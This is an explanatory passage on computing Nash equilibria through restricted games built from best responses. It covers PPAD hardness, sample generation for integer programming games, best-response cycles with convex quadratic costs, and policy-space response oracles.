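A second linear program gives player 2's probabilities. The best responses also give limits on the value of the full game. Player 1's payoff from a best response to player 2's current mixture is an upper limit, and player 1's payoff when player 2 best responds to player 1's current mixture is a lower limit. A modeller can stop once the two limits are close enough.

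### The cost of solving the restricted game

Outside zero-sum games, solving the restricted game can be hard, because finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete. In a typical PPAD problem, a huge network consists of separate directed paths and loops, and a fast rule gives the points before and after any point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path or the start of another. An end must exist because a path in a finite network cannot continue forever, but following the path to its end may take exponentially many steps.

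Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete in four-player games, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games in 2006.

Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025) note in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time* that finding an equilibrium remains PPAD-complete when every payoff is 0 or 1. The best-known general algorithm for two players, due to Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson, takes at most about 2.6ⁿ steps, up to a polynomial factor, when each player has n strategies. Ignoring that factor, the bound is roughly 14,000 steps for lists of ten strategies and 10⁴¹ for lists of a hundred. The time needed for each solution therefore depends on the length of the lists, not on the size of the full game.

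Typical games may be easier. Collevecchio and colleagues study random games with n strategies per player, in which each payoff is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and p may depend on n. Their algorithm first looks for a pure equilibrium, then for a mixed equilibrium that uses a limited number of strategies, and finally runs the Lemke–Howson algorithm. In nearly all the cases they consider, the first two searches fail so rarely that the average running time is polynomial. It is still unknown whether random two-player games in general can be solved in polynomial time on average. Their theorem does not apply directly to restricted games built from best responses, because those games are not random.

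A modeller can avoid the difficulty by accepting a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a profile at random and tells each player only their own part, and no player can gain by disobeying. The players' choices can therefore be correlated, unlike in a mixed equilibrium, where players randomize independently. The equilibrium conditions are linear in the profile probabilities for any number of players, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium of the restricted game.

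### Sample generation in integer programming games

Carvalho and colleagues developed the list method for integer programming games and called it sample generation. An integer-programming solver computes the best responses, and each round adds a strategy for only one player.

A method by Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham solves the restricted game. It tries different sets of strategies that each player might use with positive probability, usually starting with small sets. For each choice of sets, it checks whether some probabilities make each player's chosen strategies equally profitable and at least as good as that player's other strategies in the restricted game. If each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend only on the player's own strategy and one opponent's, this check is a linear program.

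A modified version saves time by considering only equilibria that use the newest strategy. This excludes no equilibria if the previous restricted game had only one. Any equilibrium of the enlarged game that did not use the new strategy would also have been an equilibrium of the previous game, so it would have to be that one. But the new strategy was added because it beats that equilibrium, which therefore cannot be an equilibrium of the enlarged game. If the previous game had several equilibria, the search may fail, and the program then goes back to an earlier restricted game.

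The main tests used knapsack games, with ten games of each size, a limit of one hour per game, and item values and effects between players drawn from −100 to 100:

| Players | Items | Games solved | Average strategies per player at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10 | about 7 |
| 2 | 80 | 9 | about 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 8 | about 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | about 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | about 7 |

A player with 100 items has up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible selections, yet about ten were enough to find an equilibrium and confirm it. In the 17 solved games with two players and 80 or 100 items, every equilibrium found was mixed. The modified version was usually faster, averaging 5.7 seconds instead of 11.8 with 80 items, and it never had to go back to an earlier game in the knapsack tests. However, it took almost 22 minutes on one game with 100 items, which the original version solved in under three.

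The method can also stop at a pure equilibrium. Carvalho and colleagues modelled two countries that arrange kidney exchanges among patients with incompatible donors, within and across their borders. In all 149 games, the method found a pure equilibrium, typically with at most two or three strategies per country.

In the two-player knapsack games, replacing the restricted game's Nash equilibrium with a correlated one made the computation much faster. Every correlated equilibrium led to a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs. With three players and 40 items, the correlated equilibrium led to such a Nash equilibrium in only three of the nine games where the computation finished.

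Sample generation stops at the first equilibrium that passes the test, so it may miss others the modeller would prefer. In their overview of integer programming games, Carvalho and colleagues describe an extension by Crönert and Minner that lists all mixed equilibria when every decision is a whole number. They also describe Cut-and-Play, which works in the opposite direction. It starts from sets that contain all the players' strategies and some impossible ones, then removes impossible ones as it proceeds.

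### Building the game from a trap

Sample generation solves a new restricted game after every addition. It takes less computation to run ordinary best-response iteration until it cycles, put the strategies from the cycle on the lists, and solve the restricted game once.

In the pay-as-bid auction, the result depends on which cycle the iteration enters. If both plants start at 10 and update simultaneously, they both move to 9, 8 and 7 and then return to 10. The lists then contain all four relevant bids, and the restricted game's solution is an exact equilibrium. But if plant 1 starts at 10 and plant 2 at 9, plant 1 bids only 8 and 10 during the cycle, and plant 2 bids only 7 and 9. In the restricted game's equilibrium, plant 1 bids 10 with probability 1/3 and plant 2 bids 9 with probability 1/2. Plant 1 could then raise its expected revenue from 400 to 405 by bidding 9, and plant 2 could raise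 its expected revenue from 420 to about 433 by bidding 10. The mixture is only approximately an equilibrium, but the modeller can add those two bids and continue with the list method.

Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Best-response Algorithms for Lattice Convex-Quadratic Simultaneous Games*, asks when the quality of such an approximation can be guaranteed. The games have convex quadratic costs, and each strategy is a list of integers with no upper or lower limits. Since there are infinitely many strategies, best-response iteration may neither stop nor cycle. For example, if two players choose x and y and have costs x² − 4xy and y² − 4xy, each player's best response is twice the other's number. If both update simultaneously from (5, 5), they move to (10, 10), then (20, 20), and so on forever, although the game has an exact potential and (0, 0) is an equilibrium.

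A sufficient condition for avoiding this is that each player's own choice affects their costs more strongly than the interaction with the other player does. If each player chooses a single number and fractions are allowed, the condition means that a player's best response moves by less than the other player's change. In general, write player 1's cost as

½xᵀQx + (Cy + d)ᵀx,

where x and y are the two players' lists of numbers. The condition requires all the singular values of Q⁻¹C to be below 1, so that multiplying by this matrix shortens every non-zero vector, and the same must hold for player 2. Sankaranarayanan proves that the iteration then either stops at a pure equilibrium or cycles. If it cycles, no player can gain more than a calculable amount by leaving any mixed equilibrium of the restricted game.

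In one example, player 1's cost is x² − 0.2xy − 0.9x and player 2's is y² + 0.2xy − 1.1y. Starting from (0, 0), the iteration moves through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), then returns to (0, 0). In the restricted game's equilibrium, each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and this is also an exact equilibrium of the full game. The guarantee's formula only bounds player 1's gain from deviating at about 5.2, which is far larger than the costs in the restricted game, all 0.1 or less.

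Without the condition, a player's gain from deviating from the mixture can be arbitrarily large. In another example from the same work, each player chooses a pair of whole numbers, and the iteration cycles with both players using only (0, 1) and (M, 0), where M is a large even number. In the equilibrium of the game restricted to these two pairs, each player chooses each pair with probability 1/2 and has an expected cost of zero. But player 1 could lower this cost by M²/8, or 1,250 if M is 100, by choosing (M/2, 0), which was never a best response during the cycle.

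Sankaranarayanan tested the approach on 240 games between retailers who set whole-number prices for three to six products each, keeping only games that satisfied the condition. With two retailers, it took 0.07 seconds on average, compared with 0.10 seconds for sample generation. With three, it took 0.15 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds. With four or five, it took less than a second on average, while sample generation solved none of the 40 games within two minutes. In every game, the result was an exact equilibrium to within numerical error, and Sankaranarayanan conjectures that the approach always gives an exact equilibrium under the condition.

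### Approximate best responses from learning algorithms

In large games such as poker, a strategy prescribes an action for every possible situation, so no solver can search all the strategies. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues adapted the list method to these games and called the result policy-space response oracles. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves a strategy by trial and error, trains an approximate best response to the opponents' current mixtures. The program adds this strategy to the list and estimates the restricted game's payoffs by simulating matches between the listed strategies.

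A separate rule sets the mixture that the next strategy is trained against, and different rules reproduce the earlier methods. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy gives best-response iteration, weighting every strategy trained so far equally gives a form of fictitious play, and using an equilibrium of the restricted game gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues observed that when players learn side by side, each player's strategy can become so closely adapted to its training partner that it performs poorly against anyone else. Training against a mixture reduces this problem.

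The proof that the list method ends at an equilibrium assumes exact best responses and exact payoffs. A learning algorithm may miss a profitable strategy, so the mixture may still be far from an equilibrium even when training finds no improvement. Longer training or several independent attempts make a missed improvement less likely. In games small enough to compute exact best responses, the modeller can measure how much each player could still gain by switching strategies.
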